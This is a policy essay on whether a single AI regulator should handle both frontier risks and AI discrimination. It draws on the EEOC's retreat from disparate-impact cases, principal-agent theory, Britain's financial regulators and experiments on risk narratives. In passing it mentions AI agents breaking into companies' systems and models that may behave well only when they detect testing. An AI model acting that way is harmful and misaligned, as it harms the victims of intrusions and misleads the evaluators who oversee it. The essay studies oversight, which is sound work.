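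The commission has since gone beyond closing cases. In October 2026 it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening job applicants for criminal records, according to Colvin (2026), *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. Such screening is a classic subject of disparate-impact claims because arrest rates differ by race. The commission has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid unintentional discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

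In December 2026 the EEOC's commissioners voted two to one to stop requiring companies to report the race and sex of their workers. The EEOC had used these reports for six decades to look for signs of discrimination, according to *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (Hsu, 2026). A future president could quickly withdraw the order on disparate impact and tell the EEOC to take such cases again, but it would be harder to recover data that the commission did not collect.

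Derek Mobley can continue his case against Workday without the commission's help, partly because he is trying to represent a very large group, which makes the case worth a lawyer's time. Most victims are in a weaker position. If unfair refusals cost 10,000 people £2,000 each, hardly any of them will find it worth hiring a lawyer and a statistician, even though their combined loss is £20 million. One of the main reasons for having a public agency is that it can investigate on behalf of all of them.

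Officials who leave discrimination out of the remit of a frontier AI body usually say that another body already deals with it. Leaving it to another body protects people only if that body keeps acting. Before April 2025, an American official could have pointed to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and been largely right. Five months later, the EEOC was closing its cases, although Congress had not changed its remit.

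## What happens when one body has two missions

If a single body dealt with both groups of AI risk, neither group would depend on another agency's willingness to act. But the two would compete for the same staff, money and attention. The main argument for keeping the missions apart is that a body with both, called a *multiple-goal agency*, tends to neglect whichever goal is harder for outsiders to see, even if everyone who works there cares about both.

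### Why people neglect what nobody measures

The argument comes from the economics of pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) introduces it with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography pupils the answers to the state's tests to improve her rating.

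In the model, an employer cannot observe effort directly, only results that also depend on luck. The employer therefore pays a fixed salary plus a bonus for measured results. When there is only one task, the combined gain to employer and worker is

B(t) − C(t) − ½rα²σ²

Here *t* is the worker's effort, *B* its benefit to the employer and *C* its cost to the worker. The bonus rate is α, σ² is how much luck affects the measured result, and *r* is how much the worker dislikes risk. The last term is the extra pay the employer must offer because a bonus makes the worker's income uncertain. Bonuses should therefore be higher where measurement is more accurate.

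When workers have a second task, a bonus also affects how they divide their time. Suppose a teacher finds an hour of class discussion as tiring as an hour of test practice. If the school pays a bonus for test scores, the teacher can earn more for the same effort by moving an hour from discussion to practice, so even a small bonus is a reason to move every hour. The school can't solve this with a matching bonus for good discussion, because it can't reliably measure how good a discussion is. It may do best to pay a flat salary and rely on the work teachers will do willingly. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought this might explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure part of the output well.

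The school could also redesign the jobs. If one teacher handles test practice and another handles discussion, the school can pay the first based on results and give the second a fixed salary, so the bonus no longer draws anybody away from discussion. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the employer does best to put the most easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, even when the two workers are equally able. This result depends on some extra assumptions, and splitting the jobs only helps where the tasks can be separated in practice.

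### From workers to government agencies

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applied this reasoning to American federal agencies. Congress sets an agency's goals but can't watch everything it does. Congress can't offer bonuses, but it can change the agency's budget, widen or narrow its jurisdiction, and call its head to an unpleasant hearing. Biber predicts that an agency will underperform on a goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with goals that are easier to measure. Both conditions matter. If work on one goal makes another easier, the agency has a reason to pursue both.

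This can happen even if the agency's staff share all of Congress's aims and no industry has captured the agency. As long as Congress is unsure of the agency's motives and rewards the work it can see, the agency has a reason to put its effort into that work.

An agency could avoid this problem by finding better ways to measure the neglected goal, but Biber gives several reasons why this often fails. Some things cost too much to measure. In the 1980s, one researcher estimated that full information on yearly changes in one bird species in one national forest could cost more than $1 million a year. Other things, such as the beauty of a landscape, are matters of judgement. Agencies also tend to pay less than private employers and attract people by offering a clear mission, so their recruits are likely to believe in the mission the agency already has.

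Biber's main example is the US Forest Service. In 1897 Congress wanted the national forests managed for water and timber. It added recreation, grazing and wildlife in 1960, and in 1976 required the Service to maintain the diversity of plants and animals. Some of these goals conflict, since nobody can clear-cut a hillside and also keep it as wilderness. Timber was easy to count, and managers judged their staff by timber quotas. In the 1950s more than 90% of the Service's professional employees were foresters, trained mainly to grow and harvest trees.

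Timber production kept rising through the late 1970s and the 1980s. When biologists warned in the 1970s that logging was harming the spotted owl, which depends on very old forest, the Service was slow to collect information about the bird. One historian of the dispute thought officials had a "fundamental desire not to know more", because anything they learned could only interfere with their plans. In 1991 congressional auditors found that the Service had regularly failed to do the wildlife monitoring it had promised.

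The neglect had other causes besides measurement. The Reagan White House and members of the congressional committees that funded the Service pressed it to cut more timber, and part of its budget came from timber sales. The Service was partly doing what its overseers wanted, as Biber acknowledges. The case fits his theory, but we can't tell from it how much of the neglect the theory explains.

The Service changed mainly because of outside pressure. Lawsuits over the owl led to a large fall in logging, and spending on wildlife rose at about the same time. The Service had also begun hiring people from a wider range of professions, who were more inclined than the foresters to favour environmental protection.

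Biber describes five remedies, and only one of them is to break up the agency.

| Remedy | American example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators take the decision back | Since 1964 only Congress can create protected wilderness areas | It uses up legislators' time |
| Split the agency | In 1974 Congress separated nuclear safety from nuclear research and development | The new agencies may still have to coordinate |
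| Change the agency's culture | Since 1970 agencies have had to study the environmental effects of major projects | Staff can do the paperwork without changing their plans |
| Let another agency comment | Wildlife agencies advise on licences for hydroelectric dams | The agency that decides can ignore the advice |
| Let another agency set limits | The Fish and Wildlife Service reviews projects that threaten endangered species, and citizens can sue | Lawsuits and delay |

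Economists mostly recommend splitting the missions between agencies, but Biber expects this to be useful only occasionally. He writes that it would be "just plain silly" to have separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same land. Another body would have to settle the disputes between them, and it would again have several goals.

The milder remedies can work. In 1986 Congress told the federal energy regulator to take wildlife agencies' comments on dams more seriously. The regulator then imposed more environmental conditions on dam licences, and the increase was associated with greater participation by those agencies. The Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and other water projects, hired environmental specialists because it had a duty to study environmental effects. Some scholars credit these specialists with changing how the Corps made decisions, while others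 found them isolated in units with little influence. If the law made an AI body staffed by security engineers assess discrimination, the body might change in the same way, or it might hire a couple of lawyers and give them little influence.

Giving each mission to a separate agency can also go too far. When the Port of Oakland wanted to expand, several agencies had a veto and each pursued a single goal. After years of reviews and lawsuits, they still had not settled whether the port could dredge San Francisco Bay.

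### A body with 100 staff

A small model shows when separation is worth the trouble. Suppose a body has 100 staff. It assigns *m* of them to a mission whose success is easy for outsiders to see, and *c* to a mission whose success mostly escapes notice. The value to the public is

V = 10√m + 10√c

Because of the square roots, each extra employee adds less than the one before. The two missions are equally valuable, so the best division is 50 and 50, which gives a value of 141.

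Now suppose that overseers, such as ministers and legislators, notice all of the first mission's success but only a quarter of the second's. A body that wants their approval will try to maximise 10√m + 2.5√c. It will move staff until one more person would add the same amount of *noticed* success to either mission:

5/√m = 1.25/√c

So √m is four times √c, which makes *m* sixteen times *c*. The body puts about 94 people on the visible mission and 6 on the other, and the public value falls to 121.

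If legislators replace the single body with two bodies of 50 people each, the value returns to 141, minus whatever is lost to coordination between the two. If that loss exceeds 20, the single body was better. Unequal budgets are a more serious problem. With 90 people in one body and 10 in the other, the value is only 126, and a coordination loss of 10 reduces it to 116, which is worse than keeping the single body.

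| Arrangement | Visible mission | Less visible mission | Value | After a coordination cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One body, best division | 50 | 50 | 141 | Not applicable |
| One body, overseers notice a quarter | 94 | 6 | 121 | Not applicable |
| One body, overseers notice half | 80 | 20 | 134 | Not applicable |
| Two bodies, equal budgets | 50 | 50 | 141 | 131 |
| Two bodies, unequal budgets | 90 | 10 | 126 | 116 |

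At that coordination cost, the smaller body needs at least 16 of the 100 staff before the split is worth making.

The result therefore depends on who sets the budgets. If ministers notice only a quarter of the second mission's success and fund the two bodies on that basis, they will give them 94 and 6, and the split will only add the work of coordination. Separation works better if legislators set the budgets while they are paying attention to both missions, and if the budgets are then hard to change. Separation also makes cuts more visible, because outsiders can see that a regulator has lost half its money, but few will notice when a manager moves three people from one team to another.

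Better measurement can help more than a new institution. If overseers noticed half of the second mission's success, the single body would allocate 80 to the first mission and 20 to the second. It would then produce 134, more than the unequal split produces even before coordination costs are subtracted. An annual report on the neglected mission might achieve some of this improvement.

The numbers are invented, and the model assumes that the two missions are equally valuable, which comparisons of expected loss cannot establish for AI. It also leaves out any help that one mission gives the other. A team that already has access to an unreleased AI model could test it for bias as well as hacking ability, whereas two separate bodies would each have to negotiate access.

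### Which AI mission is harder to see?

When one body handles both frontier risks and discrimination, the frontier work seems more likely to be neglected, because its successes are hard to show. If testers persuade a developer to fix a model that could have helped someone attack a power grid, ministers can't be sure that the fix prevented a blackout. An equality regulator can point to a courier who won a settlement or an employer that changed its software. On this view, a body with both missions would gradually move its staff to discrimination cases, because the people who win them are grateful for the help.

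But overseers also reward activity, and frontier work produces a lot of it. Britain's AI Security Institute can report that it has tested more than 30 models, that hacking ability doubles every few months, and that a model has completed a simulated attack for the first time. When AI agents break into other companies' systems, newspapers cover it and regulators ask questions within weeks. Biased software rarely causes an incident, and its victims rarely notice it. The US employment commission has just decided to stop collecting some of the data that could reveal such bias.

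The second argument seems stronger at present. The results of frontier work are almost impossible to see, so ministers mostly notice the work itself, which is conspicuous. A combined body set up in 2026 would probably neglect discrimination first. A long period without AI incidents could reverse this, because testers would be asking for money to prevent incidents that never seem to happen.

The same distortion can occur within a single mission. If overseers judge a testing body by the number of models it tests, it has a reason to run many standard tests. It has less reason to spend a year finding out whether a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested, even though that question may matter more.

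### Britain's single financial regulator

Britain once gave a single financial regulator two missions, but later separated them. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) was responsible for both *prudential* supervision, which checks that banks and insurers can survive losses, and *conduct* supervision, which deals with how firms treat their customers. In April 2013 two new bodies took over, in a design known as "twin peaks". The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms, while the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises conduct.

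The UK government made its case for the change in *A new approach to financial regulation* (2010). It said the FSA had to deal with everything from the soundness of global investment banks to the sales practices of the smallest high-street adviser, though prudential and conduct work needed different approaches and cultures. Consumers had not always had the protection they might have expected, and the government argued that a separate regulator would make sure nobody forgot their interests.

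Adair Turner became chairman of the FSA in September 2008, five days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. In a 2012 speech, reproduced in full in Financial Planning Today's *FSA's Lord Turner "brutally honest" about failure of banking regulation* (2012), he argued that the FSA had combined "functions best kept separate". He said the functions required different skills and that combining them had divided top managers' attention. Two years earlier, he had given a more political reason for separating them, according to Investment Executive's *Turner outlines shift in philosophy for UK regulator* (2010). With two bodies, some people would work on conduct "even when the rest of the world cares only about financial stability", and others on the soundness of banks even when everyone thought banks could never fail.

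Andrew Bailey, the first head of the PRA, had a similar view of the FSA's record. Brittain reports in *PRA* that Bailey argued that over the previous 15 years either conduct or prudential supervision had at times dominated, to the detriment of the other. There had been a "dearth of prudential supervision" in the years before the crisis, and too little conduct supervision at other times. He did not think the single regulator had shown that it could keep the two in a stable balance, and he thought it tended to play down disagreements between them. Bailey was defending a system that had just given him a job, but people outside the FSA had noticed the same swings. In June 2009 the Financial Services Consumer Panel's *The Turner Review* warned the FSA not to dilute its conduct work as it turned to prudential problems.

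This fits the staffing model, except that in the model the same mission is always less visible, while in finance the less visible mission changed. Banks looked safe before the crisis, and the market price of insurance against a bank default reached its lowest level ever in spring 2007, just before it began. Afterwards, attention turned almost entirely to whether banks would survive.

### The case against the break-up

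Turner did not think abolishing the FSA was necessary. According to Risk.net's *Lord Turner*, he supported twin peaks "in theory" but said Britain could have had many of the benefits without breaking up the regulator. The FSA later set up a separate internal prudential unit, which he thought had made supervision more effective. City AM's *Turner warns over costs of FSA shake-up* reports that he also warned about the costs of the break-up, noting that the FSA's computer systems and support services were integrated and that some staff did both prudential and conduct supervision. In Prospect's *Adair Turner the interview*, he favoured moving prudential supervision of banks to the central bank because the work overlapped, but said that in an ideal world nobody would do it in the middle of a financial crisis.

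Lord Turnbull, a former head of the civil service, objected more strongly. In *Financial Services Bill Debate* (Turnbull, 2012), he called the separation unnecessary and expected it to cause confusion. Both new regulators would need to analyse firms' business models, enforce rules and vet senior appointments, and firms would have to deal with "two shops rather than one". He declared an interest as a director of an insurance company, one of the firms affected. He preferred to keep the FSA, give the Bank of England a new duty to watch for dangers across the financial system, and have a council under the Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, oversee the arrangement.

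Turnbull also described two ways to handle connected problems. One is to put them under one roof, so that the people at the top can find the best compromise, but those people may be biased, and one side may lose without a proper debate. The other is to let separate organisations pursue their own goals and set up something above them to resolve their differences. In his view, the old system had kept organisations separate, whereas the reform would put interest rates, the stability of the financial system and the soundness of individual banks all under the Bank of England. If the Bank put too much weight on stability, nothing would correct it.

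Another complaint about the old system was that it left gaps between separate bodies. This supports clearer responsibilities or closer links, and perhaps a merger, but not a further split. Northbrook (2012), in *Financial Services Bill Debate*, recalled that when the crisis reached Britain in 2007 and 2008, "no one knew who was in charge". The Bank of England, the FSA and the Treasury shared responsibility for financial stability, and each took a narrow view of its own part. The Bank concentrated on interest rates and inflation, and the FSA on individual firms. Nobody had the job and the powers to deal with the growth of debt across the whole system, which Turner called an "underlap".

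The 2013 reform separated the FSA's missions and, at the same time, brought bank supervision together with oversight of the financial system. Even if the result was an improvement, it would be hard to tell which change caused it.

Structure may not have mattered most. In his 2012 speech, Turner blamed poor rules, regulatory structure and banking culture more than the FSA's supervision. International rules had for decades let banks operate with a small fraction of the capital they needed. *The four methods of financial system regulation* (Schmulow, 2015) ranks twin peaks the best of four ways to organise regulators, but calls it "no panacea". Singapore does well with a single authority, which is also its central bank. After one large bank's cash machines failed for seven hours in 2011, mostly before opening time, the authority made the bank hold an extra S$230 million of capital. The Netherlands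 had twin peaks in 2008, but its government still had to nationalise ABN AMRO.

### How the separate regulators have done

In the ten years after the split, no large British bank needed a public bailout, and the big banks held roughly three times as much capital relative to their risks as before the crisis. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in the United States in March 2023, the Bank of England arranged the sale of the failed bank's British subsidiary to HSBC for £1 over a weekend. But international capital rules became stricter after 2008, and a single regulator would have had to apply them too.

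The record on conduct is more mixed. On Parliament's orders, the FCA capped the cost of payday loans in 2015 so that nobody has to repay more than twice what they borrowed. Its best-known failure is London Capital & Finance, which sold the public "mini-bonds", a form of loan to the company. About 11,600 people held £237 million of them when the company collapsed in January 2019.

The FCA had authorised the company in 2016, but for other activities. Issuing mini-bonds did not require authorisation. The company still advertised that it was authorised, and many buyers took this as a sign that their money was safe. Elizabeth Gloster, a retired appeal judge, led an independent investigation and concluded in December 2020 that the FCA had not supervised the company effectively. FCA staff had looked mainly at the regulated part of the business and lacked the training to spot signs of fraud in a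 company's accounts. They had also falsely reassured some members of the public who rang to ask about the company. The government later set up a scheme to compensate investors for much of their loss. Andrew Bailey, the FCA's chief executive for most of the period, had argued in 2013 that a single regulator could not balance the two missions.

Prudential supervision of big banks can't have distracted the FCA, because the PRA was doing it. So the failure shows that a body can neglect consumers even after losing that second mission. However, the FCA still had several goals, like the agency that was broken up to create it. It had to protect consumers, keep markets honest and promote competition, and in 2014 it also took over consumer credit regulation. It was responsible for both conduct and prudential supervision of most firms outside the PRA's remit, including London Capital & Finance. Its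 staff concentrated on the activities for which they had clear duties and overlooked the unregulated business next to them, much as Biber would expect.

The government has since reversed direction on a smaller scale. In March 2025 it announced it would abolish the separate regulator for payment systems and move most of its work into the FCA, after companies complained about dealing with several regulators. Turnbull had made much the same complaint in 2012.

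### Where the comparison with AI fails

Regulatory missions conflict more sharply in finance than in AI. When a regulator orders a bank to compensate its customers, the money comes out of the bank's capital, so a conduct supervisor and a prudential supervisor can want opposite things from the same bank. British banks eventually paid about £38 billion over a single kind of mis-sold insurance. By contrast, making an AI model fairer to job applicants doesn't usually make it more likely to help an attacker. The two AI missions compete mainly for staff, computing power and attention. Since Biber's theory depends on conflicting goals, the case for separation is somewhat weaker for AI.

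Financial supervisors also have better evidence than AI regulators do. Banks fail often enough for regulators to study the causes, and a bank's capital roughly measures how much loss it can absorb. Nobody has a comparable measure of the risk that people will lose control of an AI system. Britain discovered that it had neglected prudential supervision when banks collapsed, and a body that neglected frontier risks might also not find out until serious harm had occurred.

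The most important difference is that in 2013 both financial missions went to regulators with legal powers. Levies on the industry fund those regulators, so neither mission depends on a minister's annual budget. When Britain's technology secretary told the AI Security Institute in 2025 not to focus on bias, no new regulator took over testing models for it. The existing equality regulator's budget is about a quarter the size of the institute's and has to cover every kind of discrimination. If it spent a tenth of that budget on AI, the two bodies would divide their combined AI spending roughly 97.5 to 2.5. In the staffing model, that split gives a value of about 115, lower than the 121 from a single body whose overseers notice only a quarter of one mission's success.

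## Whether concern about one group of risks reduces concern about the other

The distraction hypothesis is that attention to existential risk causes discrimination and misinformation to get less attention than they otherwise would. The small size of Britain's equality regulator does not establish this, because the regulator might be just as small today if nobody had ever worried about AI escaping human control.

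The 2023 *Nature* editorial compared talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand that draws attention away from the real issues, a comparison that Price quotes and criticises. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, by Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender, argues that companies distract regulators by warning that AI might wipe out humanity and publishing reports from their own laboratories to support the warning. Regulators, it argues, mistake these reports for science and focus on imaginary scenarios, while AI products already on sale contribute to wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that Bender still held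 much the same view of the companies' warnings in 2026.

Hanna and Bender cite, as one example, the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Joe Biden in the summer of 2023. They call the commitments "toothless" and criticise them for hinting at an apocalypse instead of emphasising real dangers. The commitments were weak, but they also covered research on bias and ways of marking AI-generated content.

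Hanna and Bender's argument also assumed that frontier risks were imaginary, and they compared language models to Magic 8 Balls, the fortune-telling toys. That assumption has become much harder to defend since AI agents broke into other companies' systems. If the risks are real, working on them is not a distraction, though it may still take time away from other work. People can therefore agree on how officials spend their time but disagree about whether those officials have been distracted.

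People who work on frontier risks have the opposite worry, that attention to discrimination and misinformation will draw attention away from frontier risks. Velasco and colleagues had this worry about the summits' broad agendas. Others complain that politicians who dislike campaigns against bias have come to distrust anything called "AI safety". If they are right, work on one group of risks can harm work on the other even when the two don't compete for people's time.

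### What could be diverted

The two groups of risks may compete for some resources but not others, so each side of the debate could be partly right. Public concern expands most easily, since someone can become more afraid of AI-assisted weapons without becoming less angry about biased hiring. Time on the political agenda is much more limited because a parliamentary committee has a limited number of sitting days. Money and staff are limited within a budget year, but a government can add to them later.

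The answer also depends on whether we measure present harms' share of attention or the total attention they receive. Suppose a committee holds ten hearings a year on AI, eight of them about present harms. After a frightening report on cyberattacks, it holds 25, ten of them about present harms. Their share has fallen from 80% to 40%, but they get two more hearings than before. The other 13 new hearings are about frontier risks, and all 15 new hearings took the place of hearings on other subjects, such as transport and housing.

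In general, if a committee holds *T* hearings on AI and a share *s* of them deals with present harms, those harms get *sT* hearings. When the total grows, that number falls only if the share shrinks by a larger factor. In the example, the share halves while the total grows two and a half times, so the number rises. Advocates could therefore accurately complain about the smaller share or welcome the larger number.

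### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives reduce public concern about immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants, the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, which made it harder to choose predictions to fit the data.

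Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts on a single topic, which was AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The control group read no headlines. "Immediate risks" means much the same as present harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would read different content in a similar tone.

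Participants then rated various outcomes. In the first study, they rated AI's *capability*, meaning how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Because this question might mix up two things, Hoes and Gilardi asked separately in the second study about an outcome's *likelihood* within ten years and its *impact* if it occurred. The third study included all three measures. The table shows the effect of reading the headlines about existential risks.

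| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
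| Capability to cause immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjustment is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi tested 27 hypotheses in the second study, and with that many tests we should expect one or two p-values to fall below the usual cut-off of 0.05 by luck.

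The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. In the first study, they also made people think it was more capable of causing immediate harm, and this increase was nearly two-thirds as large. This is the opposite of what distraction would produce, although the evidence for it was weaker in the third study.

In the second study, the rating for the impact of immediate risks fell by 0.42 on the ten-point scale. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 is just above the 0.05 cut-off, but it is nearly as much evidence of distraction as 0.049 would have been. The third study gives a better reason to doubt the effect, because the same rating rose by 0.11. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.18 to +0.40 for that change, which excludes a fall of 0.42. The simple average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.16, which is small on a ten-point scale.

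However, the third study did not repeat the second exactly. It had no British participants, and people rated all the statements about immediate risks instead of just one, so a modest effect in some settings is still possible. In the second study, the headlines also seemed to make immediate risks look more likely, which would offset the fall in their perceived impact. If a person's concern is roughly likelihood multiplied by impact, someone who began with a 7 for each would go from 49 to about 48.

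In the third study, people rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read, and rated the impact of the two as roughly equal. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded that talking about distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to current ones. The word "automatically" makes this conclusion more cautious than the article's title and better supported by the evidence.

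The experiments are much weaker evidence about institutions. Participants could rate both kinds of risk highly, but a minister who assigns ten engineers to test for hacking cannot also assign them to test for bias. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions after people had read five headlines, while officials hear from lobbyists, advisers and foreign governments for years. By February 2024 the control group had also lived through a year of news about AI and extinction. If that coverage had already distracted people from other risks, it would have affected every group, so the effect would not show up in a comparison between them.

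The regressions also estimate only the effect of existential headlines on concern about immediate harms, so they do not test whether a broad agenda weakens concern about frontier risks.

### The finite pool of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a *finite pool of worry*, so becoming more worried about one threat makes them less worried about others. In Discover's *Understanding the Climate State of Mind*, Weber uses this to explain why American concern about climate change fell after the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and again during the financial crisis of 2008.

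*Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews the later research, which is mixed. Studies in Britain and the United States found some support in the recession after 2008 for the theory that people have a limited capacity for worry. But recessions also change people's incomes and voting habits, so it's hard to attribute a fall in environmental concern to that limit. Argentine farmers who became more concerned about climate change became less concerned about politics.

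The COVID-19 pandemic was a better test because it suddenly gave people a huge new worry. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Respondents rated the seriousness of climate change on four measures. Three did not change significantly, and the fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. During the lockdown, 55% called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, and 33% chose COVID-19.

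Public discussion changed far more. The share of location-tagged British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% to 0.064%. In the United States, sharing of climate content on Facebook fell by 80% in the spring of 2020, according to *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022). Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires.

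Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found that as people in the United States, Italy and China paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. They concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but found little evidence for a finite pool of worry.

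The distinction between attention and worry matters for AI because a legislature's time is limited, much as people's attention is. Voters may stay just as concerned about biased hiring while the committee that could address it spends the session on cyberattacks. Concern about a risk may also fade gradually if people rarely hear about it, and a survey taken three months into a lockdown might be too early to detect this. The psychologist Leaf Van Boven found that directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even for a moment, made it seem more frightening and more worth reducing (CU Boulder, 2020).

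Climate change may also be an unusually lasting worry. Evensen and colleagues suggest that by 2020 it had become a "permanent member" of many British people's pool of worries. Discrimination by hiring software is newer and less familiar, so another danger might displace it more easily.

Some evidence suggests that worries reinforce each other. Błaszczyk and Dyczek analysed a survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from the autumn of 2023, during the Russian invasion. About 56% of those who said the war had changed their lives completely were highly worried about extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with about 44% of those least affected. The difference persisted after adjusting for age, sex and region. But everyone answered only once, so the war may not have caused the difference. Anxious people might report both more worry and more disruption to their lives, and some respondents may have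 been thinking of environmental damage from the war.

Błaszczyk and Dyczek also cite an experiment with the opposite result. Europeans who read a message mentioning COVID-19 or Russian aggression were less willing to support climate policies than those whose message covered only the climate. The experiment measured support for policy, which is closer than worry to what institutions respond to.

One worry can also weaken another while the second strengthens the first. Sotis (2023), in *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern*, examined surveys from 31 European countries between 2012 and 2019 with a Lotka–Volterra model, which biologists use for species that compete or eat each other. In its simplest form, for two worries *x* and *y*,

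growth rate of *x* = r₁ + a₁x + b₁y

growth rate of *y* = r₂ + a₂y + b₂x

Here r₁ and r₂ are the basic growth rates, and a₁ and a₂ measure how each concern's current level affects its own growth. The terms b₁ and b₂ measure how each concern affects the other. If b₁ is negative, *y* reduces *x*, and if it is positive, *y* increases *x*. The effect of *x* on *y*, b₂, can have a different sign. Sotis found that growing concern about the economy often reduced concern about the environment, but growing concern about the environment often increased concern about the economy.

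The distraction hypothesis is that concern about frontier risks reduces concern about present harms, while the fear of broad agendas is that present harms crowd out frontier risks. Both claims could be true, or only one of them, so evidence against the distraction hypothesis does not settle whether the fear of broad agendas is justified.

### The argument that the two worries help each other

People who reject the distraction hypothesis often also claim that work on one group of risks makes work on the other easier. A psychological version of this claim is that people who learn of one way AI can go wrong become more willing to believe in others. In Hoes and Gilardi's first study, participants saw AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, which is consistent with this.

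Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that addressing AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction threats. A regulator with a legal right to examine a model can test it for both bias and hacking ability, and a duty to report incidents can reveal problems of both kinds. Price adds an argument from Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that decisions about a technology today can limit the choices available later. A country that never holds AI companies responsible for unfair hiring tools may find it harder to hold them responsible for other harms.

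The argument works for some measures but not for others. A rule that applies only above a computing threshold does not cover a small hiring program. Measures against one group of risks can also hinder work on the other. Researchers who study bias often rely on open-weight models, which they can download and examine freely. A government worried about biological weapons might want to stop companies from releasing such models, and the researchers would have to ask the companies for access.

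A third version concerns political coalitions. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan once accepted the distraction argument but wrote in 2025 that he had been wrong. He distinguished distraction in individual opinions from distraction among the groups that influence policy, and thought events had supported neither claim. He believed the two camps had often benefited from each other's efforts since 2023, though they were unwilling to work together. This is one observer's judgement, but it carries some weight because he was admitting a mistake.

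### What happened after the alarm of 2023

Interest in existential risk from AI rose suddenly in the spring of 2023. In March, an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google to warn about the dangers of AI, and hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction. If this alarm drew much attention away from present harms, the effect might have been visible by the end of that year.

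American policy in 2023 showed little sign that concern about frontier risks distracted from risks such as discrimination and misinformation. President Biden's executive order of October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangers from the most capable models. Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections. The Bletchley summit fits the distraction hypothesis better, since three of its four discussions of risk were about frontier subjects and only one was about democracy, rights and fairness.

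President Trump revoked the whole executive order in January 2025, which removed a policy tool for addressing both groups of risk. This is a drawback of covering them in one document, but it also shows that a setback in addressing present harms does not necessarily help efforts to address frontier risks.

Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" increased after the spring of 2023. In a simple regression on search data from January 2022 onwards, a rise of one standard deviation (a typical fluctuation) in searches about existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. Several critics of the extinction warnings, including Bender and Narayanan, gained Twitter followers faster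 during or just after the period of the warnings.

Funding for some of the main organisations also increased. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, about $443,000 a year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna works, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, without giving a timetable.

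This evidence makes a sudden collapse in support for work on present harms implausible, but it has serious limits. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made people more interested in AI in general, so present harms might have gained even more if nobody had mentioned extinction. The regression was meant to account for this general interest but could not rule out other common causes. Foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so some of the August grants may reflect priorities from before the alarm about extinction. An argument about extinction can also bring its critics more followers without helping rejected applicants get a hearing.

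### Counting risks in policy documents

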